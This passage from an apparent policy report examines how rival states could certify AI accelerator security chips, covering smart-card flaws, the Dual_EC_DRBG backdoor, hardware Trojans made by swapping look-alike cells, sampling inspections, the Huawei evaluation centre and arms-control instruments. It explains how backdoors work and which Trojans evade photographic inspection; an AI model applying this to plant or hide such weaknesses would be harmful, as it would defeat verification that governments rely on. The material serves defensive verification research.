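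Microsoft, Google, Lenovo and others released software updates. It is harder to tell what happened to the certificates, because the schemes do not disclose whether a certificate ended early or expired.

Even friendly governments struggled to find out whether they were affected. In June 2017, before the public disclosure, an Austrian provider sent all EU members a warning that named two vulnerable products. Estonia's identity card was not one of them, but it used a different certified chip with the same faulty library. The Estonian government learned of the problem only in early September, shortly before municipal elections in which citizens could vote online with the card. A rival state could not count on any early warning, so a joint scheme would need a list of the components inside each certified chip and a duty to report flaws in them.

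The second Infineon flaw lasted longer. Roche (2024) showed in *EUCLEAK* that the company's signing software leaked information about the private key through the chip's electromagnetic emissions. He estimated that the flaw had gone unnoticed for 14 years and about 80 Common Criteria evaluations. According to a passage of the paper that a reader quoted on the security blog Schneier on Security (2024), all of these evaluations were at AVA_VAN.4 or 5, and certification bodies had also approved just under 30 maintenance updates.

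Laboratories had already passed chips with this flaw at AVA_VAN.5, the level that the joint profile calls for and that two rivals might choose. The attack needs physical access, expensive equipment and considerable skill, all of which earn points on the scale that evaluators use to rate attacks. But Roche's measurements took only a few minutes per device. The computation afterwards took about 24 hours, and he expected more engineering to cut that to less than an hour.

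Those figures matter more for a host state than for a thief. Suppose exploiting a comparable flaw in an accelerator's root of trust took five minutes of measurement per chip. A host with 10,000 chips would need about 830 hours, or five weeks of continuous work at a single bench, plus the time to reach each chip. The real figure would probably be higher, because an accelerator is electrically noisier than a small security chip, but it would still be far below the 10,000 team-weeks needed if each chip took a team a week to attack.

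Infineon quickly patched the flaw, and YubiKey login tokens with firmware 5.7 or later no longer have it, according to *Adventures in EM Side-channel Attacks* (Kondziela, 2025). Germany's BSI had certified some of the affected products, and their vendors had to get them recertified because the products met the requirements only with updated software, according to heise online's *EUCLEAK*. But Yubico does not let owners update a YubiKey's firmware, so older tokens keep the flaw. Before two states sign a recognition agreement, they should therefore ask whether the signing code in a root of trust can be replaced. If it cannot, one newly discovered flaw could leave the verifying side with thousands of chips whose replies it no longer trusts.

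A third case shows how a flaw can arise when one certified product is built on another. In 2019 researchers found that a certified smart card, the Athena IDProtect, leaked information about its signing key through timing. The card used a certified cryptographic toolbox from the chip maker Atmel. Janovsky and colleagues recount that the toolbox's documents described a secure set of functions and a fast set without protection against power measurement, and that the card's developers had probably used the fast set by mistake. An accelerator vendor could make a similar mistake when building in a certified root of trust.

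### Flaws across 5,356 certificates

To measure how common flaws are beyond the famous cases, Janovsky and colleagues collected the public documents for 5,356 Common Criteria certificates. Their program compared product names and versions with the US National Vulnerability Database, a public catalogue of known flaws. It found at least one flaw for 88 of the 1,631 active certificates and 274 of the 3,725 archived ones, or about 7 per cent overall.

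The true share could be much higher, because the program could match only 684 products to any database entry. More than half of those had a known flaw, but that proportion is misleading too, since a product often gets an entry only after somebody reports a flaw in it. The researchers checked a sample of the matches by hand and found about 11 per cent were wrong. They also counted flaws anywhere in a product, including parts the laboratory had not examined.

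Of the flaws they found, 59 per cent became public after the certification date. The other 41 per cent were already public by then. The vendor may have patched these before certification, but the public documents often do not say so.

Products that underwent more demanding evaluations tended to have less severe flaws. The correlation between a product's AVA_VAN level and the average severity of its flaws was −0.34, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 0 means no relationship. The correlation with the number of flaws was only −0.08. The EAL as a whole had a similar correlation with severity (−0.28) and no clear one with the number of flaws.

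This is modest evidence that deeper evaluation prevents the worst flaws. Products that reach high levels also tend to be simpler, and their vendors may be more careful, so some of the effect might have appeared without evaluation.

These statistics leave out smart cards, the products most like a root of trust. Janovsky and colleagues found only two distinct flaws across all certified smart cards, ROCA and one that affected Google's Titan security key. They excluded the category because the smart-card industry does not mainly use the public database to report flaws. The small number of reported flaws is therefore weak evidence that these chips are secure.

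The team also read 25 maintenance updates for products in which a flaw was found after certification. One update, issued three years after certification, fixed three flaws that were already public when the product was first certified. Another told users to keep a vulnerable feature switched off. Several said that a flaw was outside the scope of the certificate and gave the reasons in a confidential report. A rival state would want to read that report, though allies may accept the reasoning without seeing it.

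Some missed flaws are predictable, because a laboratory has a reason to be lenient towards the vendor that pays it and usually re-examines the same products later. A joint scheme could let the other state choose a second laboratory to repeat the work from the same files. The EUCLEAK record suggests that this would help less if both laboratories tested against the same list of known attacks.

### When the certifying state is the suspect

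Infineon did not want to sell weak chips, and as far as anyone knows the evaluators missed the flaws. A relying state has a harder problem if the certifying state wants the weakness. The leading example is Dual_EC_DRBG, a random number generator that the US National Security Agency (NSA) designed and NIST approved in 2006.

Dual_EC_DRBG stretches a short random seed into a long run of numbers, from which a chip can make keys. It uses two fixed points on an elliptic curve, *P* and *Q*. In simplified form, it works as follows:

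1. The generator holds a secret number *s*.
2. It computes the point *sQ* and outputs a number taken from it, with some bits removed.
3. It computes *sP* and takes its next secret from the result.

As with SM2, outsiders cannot practically work back from a point such as *sQ* to the secret number. But suppose whoever chose the two points started with *Q*, picked a number *d* and set *P = dQ*. That person could guess the missing bits of one output, recover the point *sQ* and multiply it by *d*. The result, *d(sQ) = s(dQ) = sP*, gives the generator's next secret and hence every later output, though the numbers would still look almost random to everyone else.

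The points in the standard came from the designers at the NSA, as slides from NIST confirm. Nobody has published the number *d* or proved that the NSA has it. People suspect that it does because the design allows a backdoor and because of documents leaked by the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden.

NIST had an early warning. Cryptographers noticed the possible backdoor while the standard was still a draft, according to NIST's own account, and the agency responded by adding a way for users to generate their own points. John Kelsey, a NIST cryptographer, wrote later that nobody seemed ever to have used it. In his slides, Kelsey (2015), in *Dual EC DRBG and NIST Crypto Process Review*, listed what had gone wrong:

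- NIST relied on the NSA for expertise in elliptic curves that it lacked itself.
- The editing committee ignored or played down criticism from outside.
- The algorithm had a champion on the committee, and there was pressure to let existing products comply.
- NIST kept poor records, which made it hard to reconstruct the decisions.

NIST's outside advisers similarly concluded that the agency had relied too heavily on the NSA, according to Computerworld's *Overreliance on the NSA led to weak crypto standard, NIST advisers find*.

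In September 2013, when news reports drew on the leaked documents, NIST told people to stop using the generator. Nextgov's *NIST Removes NSA-Tainted Algorithm From Cryptographic Standards* (2014) reported that about 70 government vendors still used it, although public doubts dated back to 2007. Reuters alleged that the NSA had paid the security company RSA to use the generator in its products, which RSA denied (Silicon UK's *NIST Stops Recommending Controversial Random Number Generator*).

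NIST announced in April 2014 that it would drop the algorithm, with no transition period. It planned to mark the algorithm as no longer approved on its validation lists and to make sure that validated modules had another generator available. It published the final standard, without the algorithm, in 2015.

### What Dual_EC_DRBG means for a FIPS certificate

A laboratory could have done its work perfectly and still validated a module with Dual_EC_DRBG, because a module that used the suspect points exactly as the standard specified would have passed the algorithm tests. If those points hid a backdoor, every module that used them as specified would have contained it.

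Beijing could therefore accept that an American laboratory was honest and still refuse its certificate because it objected to the requirements. That is why the first acceptance test is whether both states agree on them. Washington could raise the same objection, since China's cryptography regulator issued the SM2 signature standard and chose the curve that Chinese products normally use with it.

But cryptographers found the weakness by reading a public document, before the standard was final and long before the leaks. Chinese experts can read every algorithm on NIST's current list in the same way and reject any with unexplained constants, though they would need to repeat this as the list changes. Kelsey described several reforms, such as naming NSA co-authors and answering all public comments in public, but wrote that "mostly they're not enough" to prevent a repeat. He put more weight on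 hiring independent cryptographers and changing NIST's culture.

The affair also exposes a gap in an earlier proposal that the root of trust sign each number with both an American and a Chinese algorithm. If the chip draws both private keys from the same weak generator, one backdoor reveals both, so each key would need its own generator.

Alternatively, the two states could contribute to the randomness:

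1. The chip produces a random number from its own noise source.
2. Each state sends the chip another random number in encrypted form and keeps it secret from the other.
3. The chip hashes all three numbers together and generates its private key from the result.

An American or Chinese agency that could predict the chip's own number would still lack the other country's contribution. This works only if the chip actually mixes the three numbers, so someone has to check the finished circuits.

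### Does the delivered chip match the design?

Companies that design leading chips, including Nvidia, mostly have them made by outside factories. Someone with access to the design files, either on their way to the factory or inside it, could alter the circuits. Engineers call such a malicious change a *hardware Trojan*. It might, for example, make the root of trust accept unsigned firmware, even though both states had read and approved the original design.

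The most direct check is to destroy some chips and photograph their circuits:

1. Inspectors pick chips at random and remove the packaging.
2. They grind and etch away silicon from the back until the lowest layer of circuits is visible.
3. A scanning electron microscope photographs the surface in small tiles, and software joins them together.
4. Software compares each *standard cell*, a ready-made circuit such as a logic gate, with the vendor's layout file and flags any that look wrong.
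5. An analyst examines the flagged cells.

Less destructive methods are not yet practical for this job. X-ray imaging can resolve the circuits without destroying the chip, but at this level of detail it requires a synchrotron, a particle accelerator the size of a building. Infrared light passes through silicon but gives a much coarser picture.

In 2023, Puschner, Moos and colleagues tested destructive inspection on chips from four generations of manufacturing process, from 90 to 28 nanometres. One team secretly edited the chips' layout files after manufacture, and another tried to find where the chips and files differed. Editing the files was cheaper than making altered chips and gave the inspectors the same kind of mismatch to find.

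Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, reran the comparison on the same photographs with an improved method. For the six swapped cells on each chip, the two methods gave these results:

| Process | Found in 2023 | False alarms in 2023 | Found in 2026 | False alarms in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 6 of 6 | 136 | 6 of 6 | 30 |
| 65 nm | 6 of 6 | 6 | 6 of 6 | More than 5,000 |
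| 40 nm | 6 of 6 | 11 | 6 of 6 | 16 |
| 28 nm | 3 of 6 | 343 | 6 of 6 | 91 |

The original method missed half of the swapped cells on the most advanced chip. The new one missed none on any chip, although bright blemishes in the 65 nm photographs produced thousands of false alarms. An analyst has to check each false alarm, so a few hundred are tolerable but thousands are not. Processing the 28 nm chip took little more than a day with a laptop and a few hours of human review, not counting the time to prepare and photograph it.

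Six cells per chip is a small test, and the 2023 team picked its replacements without looking for cells that resembled each other. A skilled attacker would look for them. Dorschel and colleagues compared the cells in each factory library by the positions of their *vias*, the small vertical connections that appear as bright dots in the photographs. At 28 nm they found five pairs with identical dots but different functions, such as a gate that passes a signal unchanged and one that reverses it. The 90 nm and 40 nm libraries each had one such pair, and the 65 nm library had pairs that were nearly identical.

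By the study's counts, about 9,600 cells on the 28 nm chip are of a type that looks identical to another type. A swap in any of them would probably get past both methods. To show the danger, the researchers altered the layout of a small open-source processor so that its permission check for protected functions always granted access. At 28 nm this took two swapped cells. They did not manufacture the chip, and a tester who tried to use a protected function without permission would have noticed the change. A Trojan that waited for a trigger would need more swaps, giving inspectors more to find unless every swapped cell had an identical-looking counterpart.

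As a remedy, the researchers redesigned the 28 nm chip without the nine cell types in the five identical pairs. The chip grew by only 0.013 per cent, and its speed and power use changed by less than 0.05 per cent. An attacker could still insert the banned cells, but each would now replace a cell that looks different. Two states could ban these cells in the joint profile and require the vendor to give evaluators the via positions for every cell in the library.

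### Leading-edge chips

Today's leading AI accelerators are made on processes sold as 5 nm or smaller, much finer than those used for the chips in these studies. Dorschel and colleagues expect cells to become harder to tell apart as they shrink, because tighter designs are more regular. The evidence for this is thin, since the 90, 65 and 40 nm libraries were about equally distinguishable and only the single 28 nm library was markedly harder to distinguish.

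*Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs* describes a competition at 7 nm in which four teams, with 23 designers in total, tried to make chip layouts hard to tamper with before manufacture, while three experts tried to insert Trojans. Even highly optimised layouts kept some exploitable weak points. The competition did not test whether inspectors could find a Trojan in a finished chip, so the success rate of such inspections at 7 nm and below is still unknown.

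The newest chipmaking processes may also interfere with this method, because some makers have begun to run power wiring across the back of the chip, the side that inspectors grind down and photograph.

A factory can also change how a transistor behaves by altering the impurities in the silicon. Photographs don't show this alteration because it doesn't change any visible shape. Special microscope techniques can reveal it, but Dorschel and colleagues expect them to be costly and difficult to apply to an entire chip.

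The comparison also starts from the vendor's layout file, so it would not reveal a hidden function that the designers put there. The only way to find one is to study the design, much as British officials did with Huawei's source code. A host state's engineers would therefore have to read the design of the root of trust, and then check that the layout file came from that design.

### How many chips to inspect

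Since inspection destroys the chip, inspectors can examine only a sample. If a fraction *p* of the chips is altered and inspectors pick *n* at random, the chance that every chip in the sample is genuine is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If 1 per cent are altered, a sample of 299 has just over a 95 per cent chance of including at least one altered chip, since 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 0.05.

| Share of chips altered | Inspections for 95% confidence | Inspections for 99% confidence |
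|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 44 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |

The number of chips inspectors must destroy hardly depends on the size of the consignment, as long as it is large. A smaller consignment needs slightly fewer inspections but loses a larger share of its chips. If 10 of 1,000 chips were altered, inspectors would have to destroy about 260.

If an accelerator costs $30,000, 300 of them would cost $9 million. If each takes a week, one laboratory would need almost six years. Photographing only the root of trust and its connections would save much of that time, since they are a small part of the chip.

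The sample sizes in the table are large enough only if inspectors recognise every altered chip they examine. If they recognise only half, as the 2023 method did with swapped cells at 28 nm, and the misses are random, the sample has to double to about 600. But misses are unlikely to be random when an attacker makes the same change to every altered chip. If the change is a swap between two identical-looking cells, inspectors will overlook it however many chips they examine.

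An attacker at the factory would probably not alter just 1 per cent of the chips in this way. Factories print chips from a set of patterned plates called masks, so a change to the masks affects every chip made from them. To alter only a few chips, the attacker would need a second set of masks, which costs millions of dollars for the most advanced chips. If inspectors can see a mask change at all, a handful of chips from each production batch is enough to find it, so money is better spent on sharper images than on more samples.

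Sampling is more useful against changes made after printing, such as replacing genuine chips with copies or modifying them in a workshop. Inspectors might be able to find these by comparing photographs of the delivered chips with each other and looking for an odd one out. The vendor would then not have to hand over its layout file, which is its most valuable secret.

Whether a small number of altered chips should worry a state depends on what it fears. A host that wants to train a large model in secret needs thousands of chips with false location or usage reports, so inspecting 300 chips would almost certainly expose it. A spy may need only one altered chip, and if one chip in 10,000 has a hidden function, a sample of 300 has a 3 per cent chance of including one.

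Photographs would also miss differences in the settings that chip makers commonly burn into each chip after manufacture, for example to switch off faulty sections. These settings can make two chips with identical circuits behave differently. Before destroying a chip, inspectors would need to read out its settings and compare them with the vendor's list explaining what each one does.

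## How have rival states checked equipment they did not trust?

In 2005 BT, which runs much of Britain's telephone network, signed a contract to buy equipment from Huawei. British intelligence later warned that the Chinese state might use such equipment to intercept or disrupt traffic. The government did not ask for a certificate, and British engineers have instead examined Huawei's products since November 2010 at the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) in Banbury, Oxfordshire.

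### Huawei's money, British staff

Huawei paid for the centre and employed its staff. In January 2013 it had 22 staff, all UK nationals, according to *Foreign involvement in the Critical National Infrastructure* (2013), a report by Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee, which oversees Britain's intelligence agencies. The director had been a deputy director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. Staff had to pass the same vetting as intelligence officers, and some recruits had to leave after failing it.

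GCHQ defended the arrangement, arguing that Huawei's own employees could see the company's internal database of defects and had more influence over its engineers than outside contractors would. But the committee called the centre "self-policing" and recommended that GCHQ employ the staff. It also observed that better engineering would not protect Britain against a deliberately planted weakness.

The government's National Security Adviser then reviewed the centre and decided that its staff should remain Huawei employees. The UK Government's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre* (2013) explains that Huawei had signed non-disclosure agreements with hundreds of suppliers, which would have complicated outsiders' access to the code. An AI accelerator vendor would face the same difficulty because it usually licenses parts of its design from other companies.

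The review did give GCHQ more control. GCHQ would lead the appointment of senior staff and chair a new oversight board, with a Huawei executive as deputy chair. The board worked by consensus, but if members disagreed, GCHQ could make the decision. Every year, vetted auditors from Ernst & Young checked whether Huawei's headquarters had interfered with the centre's budget, staffing or work. When the centre moved in 2018, the British government and Huawei's headquarters had to approve the new building's security.

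The centre therefore met the acceptance test that requires the relying state to have its own people among the evaluators. But the evaluators could examine only what Huawei sent, and Huawei did not begin to release all the code they needed until March 2012, seven years after the BT contract.

### Matching the code to the equipment

Engineers at the centre read *source code*, which programmers write. The equipment runs a *binary*, a file of machine instructions that other software builds from the source code. Unless the two match, a clean review of the source code says little about the equipment. The centre tried to compare them in four steps:

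1. Huawei supplied the source code and the tools for building it.
2. The centre built its own binary.
3. It compared this with the binary that Huawei had released for British networks.
4. It looked for an innocent explanation for each difference, such as a date that the tools insert automatically.

The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2018* (2018) describes two problems with Britain's checks of Huawei equipment. Huawei had been sending the centre only part of its source code, and when it sent everything again in 2017, every new package contained more code. Huawei's engineers also could not reliably build the same binary twice. They worked with the centre on four products, and only one could be rebuilt consistently. The board therefore offered "only limited assurance" that Britain had dealt with the risks.

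A year later, that success was of no practical use because no British operator could install the version, which depended on other software versions that their networks did not have. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2019* (2019) attributes the problems to Huawei's way of building software. The computers it used still held files from earlier builds, some tools gave a different result each time, and the centre could not easily recreate many of the build set-ups. The centre and GCHQ's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) agreed that redesigning the whole process would be better than continuing to match products one by one.

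By the end of 2019 the centre had matched eight builds, according to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2020* (2020). Each match was still a special project, and the NCSC doubted that Huawei could continue this work. Britain's four operators were also running five versions of the same 5G base station, and the centre had to analyse each version.

The centre was better at finding flaws. In 2018 its 38 staff completed 39 product evaluations and reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues to operators, many of them basic mistakes such as default passwords. Huawei (2019) claimed that the board's report for that year confirmed its equipment had no backdoors, but the board had written only that the NCSC did not believe the defects resulted from Chinese state interference. The centre could not have ruled out a backdoor, because it could not show that the code it read was the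 code that ran. Its engineers also could not read all of the code. GCHQ had told the parliamentary committee in 2008 that it was "just impossible" to go through over a million lines and be sure of finding every problem.

Careless engineering also makes a deliberate backdoor easier to hide, because one more mistake among hundreds would not look suspicious. Two states could reasonably refuse to evaluate an accelerator's firmware until the vendor shows it can build the same binary twice. Reproducing a build should be easier for a root of trust, whose firmware is much smaller than a base station's.

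The centre normally told the NCSC, the affected operators and Huawei about a flaw at the same time. For vulnerabilities of national significance, it could delay giving Huawei the details while Britain protected itself, and it did so in 2019. A rival state would object to such a delay in telling its vendor, because the evaluating country's intelligence service could exploit the flaw in the meantime.

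### Sanctions from a third country

American sanctions did more damage to the arrangement than any flaw the centre found. In May 2019 the United States put Huawei on its Entity List, which restricts the supply of American technology to listed companies. The centre belonged to Huawei's British subsidiary, so the listing made it harder for the centre to buy testing tools. On 1 November 2020 the centre moved to a new Huawei-owned company that was not on the list.

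Huawei also began to replace American components in its products, and early results suggested that the centre would have to do much more work to examine hardware. After the United States tightened the rules again in 2020, the NCSC advised operators to stop buying certain products because it might no longer be able to give enough assurance about them. The government decided to remove Huawei from Britain's 5G networks by 2027.

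A joint scheme for AI chips would be exposed in the same way, since its evaluators would probably need American design software and microscopes. Each state would have to exempt the evaluators from its export controls, and the two would have to make sure no third country could cut off the evaluators' access to these tools.

Even the agreed rules needed continued attention. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2021* (2021) records that a contractual matter had, in practice, limited the NCSC's freedom to choose which products the centre examined. Huawei's letter giving the centre's director authority over money and staff had also expired in December 2020 before a new one arrived. Two years later, no further report had appeared. City AM's *Dorries blamed as Huawei watchdog report goes unpublished for two years* relayed a newspaper's claim that a British minister, Nadine Dorries, had decided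 to shelve it.

### Source code in a reading room

Many vendors offer governments a much weaker arrangement than the Huawei centre. Microsoft set up its Government Security Program in January 2003, and China joined the next month through CNITSEC, the evaluation body with suspected links to Chinese intelligence. The programme let approved officials read Windows source code under Microsoft's conditions. In 2016 Microsoft opened a centre in Beijing where they could do so.

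At Banbury, the British government approved the evaluation programme and received the findings. In a reading room, the vendor decides what visitors see, which tools they may use and what they may take away. The amount of code is also a problem. If Windows has about 50 million lines and an engineer can read 1,000 carefully in a day, reading it all once would take one engineer about 200 working years. Microsoft also changes the code with patches every month.

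China wanted more than access to the code. In May 2014 it barred Windows 8 from new government computers without fully explaining why. Microsoft and a state-owned Chinese company later produced a special edition of Windows 10 that let Chinese agencies control updates and use their own encryption. Control over updates may have mattered more to Beijing than reading the code, because it gave Chinese officials a say over every later version.

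Reading rooms also worry the vendor's own government. In 2017 Reuters reported that Hewlett Packard Enterprise had let a Russian company review the source code of ArcSight, a program the Pentagon used to detect attacks on its networks. The review was for Russian certification, but a reviewer may find a flaw and keep it secret. Symantec, an American security company, had by then stopped allowing such reviews.

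Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company, tried to answer the objection about binaries. Visitors to the centre it opened in Zurich in 2018 could build its software from source and compare the result with the public version. The United States still banned sales of the software in 2024, arguing that Moscow could pressure the company and misuse its access to customers' computers. Antivirus software receives new instructions several times a day, so a match on the day of a visit is weak evidence of what the software will do a week later.

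### One detector, two suspicious states

Arms-control inspectors face a harder version of this problem because both states must trust the same instrument. If a state declares that a sealed container holds a nuclear warhead, a good radiation detector could confirm it, but the detailed readings would also reveal how the warhead works.

- If the host supplies the detector, the inspectors fear a hidden switch that makes it report a warhead when the container holds a decoy.
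- If the inspectors supply it, the host fears that it will record secrets or spy on the site.

Host states have some reason to fear that inspection equipment will be used to spy on them. In 1999 American newspapers reported that the United States had hidden eavesdropping equipment in the system that United Nations inspectors used to monitor Iraq's weapons sites.

Arms-control specialists call the inspectors' checks on an instrument *authentication* and the host's checks *certification*, even if no laboratory issues a certificate.

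The United States and the Soviet Union avoided much of the problem by measuring very little. Their 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned the SS-20 but allowed the SS-25, and the first stages of the two missiles looked alike. Inspectors used neutron detectors to tell the three-warhead SS-20 from the single-warhead SS-25 without opening the canisters. Under the later START and New START treaties, inspectors could use neutron detectors to check a host's claim that an object was non-nuclear.

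Both sides can follow the arithmetic. Suppose the detector counts an average of 100 neutrons a minute from the surroundings. Random variation is roughly the square root of the count, or 10. If the two sides agree to treat any count above 140 as suspicious, a harmless object will exceed the limit by chance less than once in 10,000 readings. Inspectors can test the detector beforehand with a small radioactive source, and the host can examine it before letting it near a missile.

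Inspectors carried out 328 on-site inspections under New START, though many did not involve radiation measurements. The radiation detectors worked, but inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

### Random selection and joint custody

More revealing measurements need stronger safeguards. The usual proposal is for both sides to design the instrument together and then use chance to discourage cheating:

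1. The host builds ten identical detectors from the agreed design.
2. The inspectors pick one at random for the measurement and another to take home.
3. Both sides put seals on the first detector and lock it in a room that neither can enter alone.
4. The inspectors' laboratory dismantles the second and compares its circuits and software with the design.

The detector that measured the warhead might still contain secret data, so the inspectors cannot take it home. They have to judge it by examining an identical detector.

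If the host alters five of the ten detectors, it succeeds only if the inspectors use an altered one and dismantle a genuine one. The chance of that is 5/10 × 5/9, or about 28 per cent, the highest the host can achieve. If the inspectors dismantle three, the host does best by altering two, which gives it about a 13 per cent chance of success and a 53 per cent chance of being caught. These figures assume that the laboratory recognises every alteration it sees.

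Seals protect the chosen detector between visits, but a seal is useful only if the other side cannot copy it. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, long used small metal caps with random scratches inside. Inspectors photographed the scratches before fitting a cap, and later removed the cap and sent it to headquarters in Vienna for comparison with the photograph.

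### Information barriers

An *information barrier* lets a detector make a detailed measurement without showing it to anyone. The detector and a small computer sit inside a shielded box, which has a few red and green lights on the outside. The computer compares the measurement with agreed limits, turns on the right lights and erases the data. If somebody opens the box during a measurement, the power cuts off.

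The Trilateral Initiative, which the United States, Russia and the IAEA began in 1996, developed a system for checking plutonium from dismantled weapons without revealing exact measurements. Inspectors would learn only whether a container held plutonium, whether its isotopes were typical of weapons and whether its mass exceeded an agreed minimum. In August 2000, American scientists at Los Alamos used such a system to measure a real weapon component in front of a Russian delegation. Russian engineers later built a version at Sarov, one of their weapons laboratories, and demonstrated it in 2009 with unclassified plutonium.

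By then the Initiative had been over for seven years. Its participants had largely worked out the measurement and drafted a model legal agreement, but Washington and Moscow never brought one into force. Engineers from rival states can therefore develop an instrument together and still have no agreement under which to use it.

From 2007, Britain and Norway studied how a state without nuclear weapons could help verify the dismantling of a warhead. In a 2009 exercise, Norway played the nuclear-armed state, British officials played the inspectors, and a radioactive cobalt source stood in for the plutonium. The two countries also built an information barrier together, which showed that a state without access to weapon secrets could help design the instrument. They had more difficulty finding a way for inspectors to authenticate it after the host had been alone with it. Because Britain and Norway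 are allies, neither side had a strong reason to cheat in the exercise.

Inspectors who use an information barrier must be able to trust its computer. They can test it with a known sample, but a hidden switch could let it pass every test and give a false result only when a real decoy arrived. In 2019 two Princeton researchers, Moritz Kütt and Alexander Glaser, built an information barrier around the 6502, a 1975 processor that powered early home computers. Its designers could not have known that anyone would use it to inspect warheads, so an old chip bought at random is unlikely to contain a switch for that purpose. The 6502 also has only about 3,500 transistors, few enough for experts to check one by one, whereas a leading AI accelerator has tens of billions.

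### Instruments the IAEA shares

The IAEA works daily with instruments inside plants controlled by a state under suspicion. Some belong to the plant's operator, who needs the same measurements to run the plant. The agency can copy the signal close to the sensor, before it reaches the operator's computer, and seal the cables and cabinets in between. It also tests the instruments against its own samples.

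IAEA cameras digitally sign each picture inside a sealed housing, so inspectors can detect a forged or altered image. An accelerator that signs a timed location challenge works on the same principle. The IAEA has an advantage because it supplies the camera and can take it away for examination.

The host may still distrust the camera. After an attack on a centrifuge workshop at Karaj in June 2021, Iranian officials suggested that saboteurs might have used the IAEA's cameras. The agency denied it, but Iran kept replacement cameras out for months. In December the agency agreed to let Iranian security officials examine a sample camera with inspectors present. The new cameras were then installed, but in June 2022 Iran removed 27 IAEA cameras for a political reason, after the agency's board criticised the country.

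### From detectors to accelerators

Not all of these practices would work for AI chips:

| Practice | Nuclear detector | AI accelerator |
|---|---|---|
| Joint design | Both sides can study every part | Feasible for the root of trust, but the vendor keeps the rest secret |
| Random selection | Inspectors dismantle the twin of the one detector in use | Inspectors can destroy a sample, but thousands of untested chips stay in use |
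| Joint custody | The detector sits in a locked room between visits | The chip runs day and night, and the host's staff must repair and cool it |
| Information barrier | Lights replace the secret reading | The chip can report only whether a limit was broken, but the barrier is inside a chip that the vendor designed |
| Fixed design | Nobody needs to change it for years | Firmware needs security patches |

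Checking an arms-control detector differs from checking an accelerator mainly in where the secrets are. In arms control the warhead is secret but the detector need not be, so both sides can take the detector apart. An accelerator contains its designer's trade secrets and handles the host's models and data, so both the designer and the host have a reason to keep inspectors out.

A state could still treat some equipment around the accelerator like a detector. The server that sends the timed challenge needs an accurate clock and little else. The device that the host places between the network and the chip to scramble the server's numbers needs only a source of random numbers and a few standard calculations. Two states could design both together, build a few dozen spares, dismantle some and seal the rest. Devices that record traffic between accelerators would be harder to treat this way, because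 they have to keep up with very fast links and so need modern chips of their own. A 1975 processor would be far too slow for that.

Britain could inspect Huawei largely because Huawei wanted to sell there and hoped that British approval would reassure other customers. A chip vendor that wants access to a rival's market has a similar motive, but that motive disappears if either government blocks the sale. American and Soviet inspections did not depend on sales, because each side opened its missile bases to see the other's. If only one state's chips had to respond to location checks, its rival would have much less to lose by shutting the inspectors out.

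## What form of joint certification could both sides accept?

No existing scheme passes all six acceptance tests when the relying state is a rival. The table rates the Chinese regimes from an American official's point of view and the other schemes from a Chinese official's.

| Acceptance test | Common Criteria under the CCRA | FIPS 140-3 | Chinese regimes | S.A.F.E. |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both states agree the requirements | Partly: rivals could write their own profile, but China has no vote in the arrangement | Partly: the core text is international, but NIST chooses the algorithms | Partly: China uses related international texts, but with its own algorithms, and its AI chip lists reward domestic production | Partly: customers set their own thresholds, but cloud companies wrote the requirements |
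| The relying state trusts the evaluators or has its own among them | No: intelligence agencies run several of the certification bodies | No: only American and Canadian officials review the work | No: Western researchers link CNITSEC to Chinese intelligence | No: an American-led programme approves the reviewers |
| The relying state can repeat the finding | No: the full technical report stays confidential | No: the laboratory's report stays private | No: the AI chip lists give levels without findings | Partly: anyone can repeat a review of open code, but not of closed code |
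| Evaluators look for hidden functions | Partly: deep evaluations cover all the security code, but recognition mostly stops at EAL2 | No: testers work through a fixed list | No: the AI chip lists favour trusted suppliers instead | Partly: reviewers read source code but do not treat the vendor as an attacker |
| Someone matches the delivered chip to the evaluated one | No: the vendor runs the delivery checks | No: laboratories test samples | No: the regimes publish no such comparison | Partly: hashes identify the firmware but not the circuits |
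| Evaluators examine updates | Partly: officials can accept a minor change from the vendor's description | Partly: owners may install a patch before anyone reviews it | Partly: the certifier decides whether to review a reported change | Yes, if the vendor pays for the follow-up review |

Two states could improve several of these ratings by agreeing to write a shared profile, give each other the full technical report and review every patch. But no wording will make a state trust evaluators its rival controls. The four arrangements below differ mainly in who does the evaluating.

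### Parallel certification

Under parallel certification, a laboratory in each state evaluates the same product against the same profile, and each state issues its own certificate. This is not strictly mutual recognition, because each state relies only on its own laboratory. The rival's certificate still has some value, because a government that has certified a chip will find it harder to claim later that the chip has a backdoor as an excuse to leave the treaty.

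Suppose an American vendor sells accelerators to data centres in China, and the United States uses the timed location check to confirm that they stay there. The two states could proceed as follows:

1. *Drafting the profile.* Negotiators start from a text like the joint profile sketched earlier. Either state may add a threat, and neither may delete the other's. Each state also names its own signature algorithm, and the chip signs with both.
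2. *Fixing the product.* The vendor gives both laboratories the same design files for the root of trust and its connections to the rest of the chip. Each laboratory builds the firmware from source and checks that it gets the same file as the other. *Double Blind Evals* (2026), a paper on confidential audits of AI models, relies on the same technique.
3. *Choosing samples.* Officials from both states pick chips at random from each production batch and draw lots to decide which laboratory gets which chip.
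4. *Evaluating separately.* The laboratories do not discuss the chip until both have finished.
5. *Exchanging findings.* Each laboratory sends the other a hash of its list of findings, and only then the list itself. Neither can copy from the other's list or quietly shorten its own. For attacks on the private key, the list gives the result and the score but not the method.
6. *Issuing certificates.* Each state's certification body publishes a certificate that names the same chip version and firmware hash.

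The two lists also give a rough estimate of how many flaws both laboratories missed. Suppose the American laboratory finds 20 flaws and the Chinese laboratory finds 15, with 10 on both lists. The Chinese laboratory found half of the flaws on the American list. If it also found half of all the flaws, there are about 30 in total. The laboratories know of 25 between them, so about 5 remain. The real number is probably higher, because some flaws are hard for everyone to find, as EUCLEAK was.

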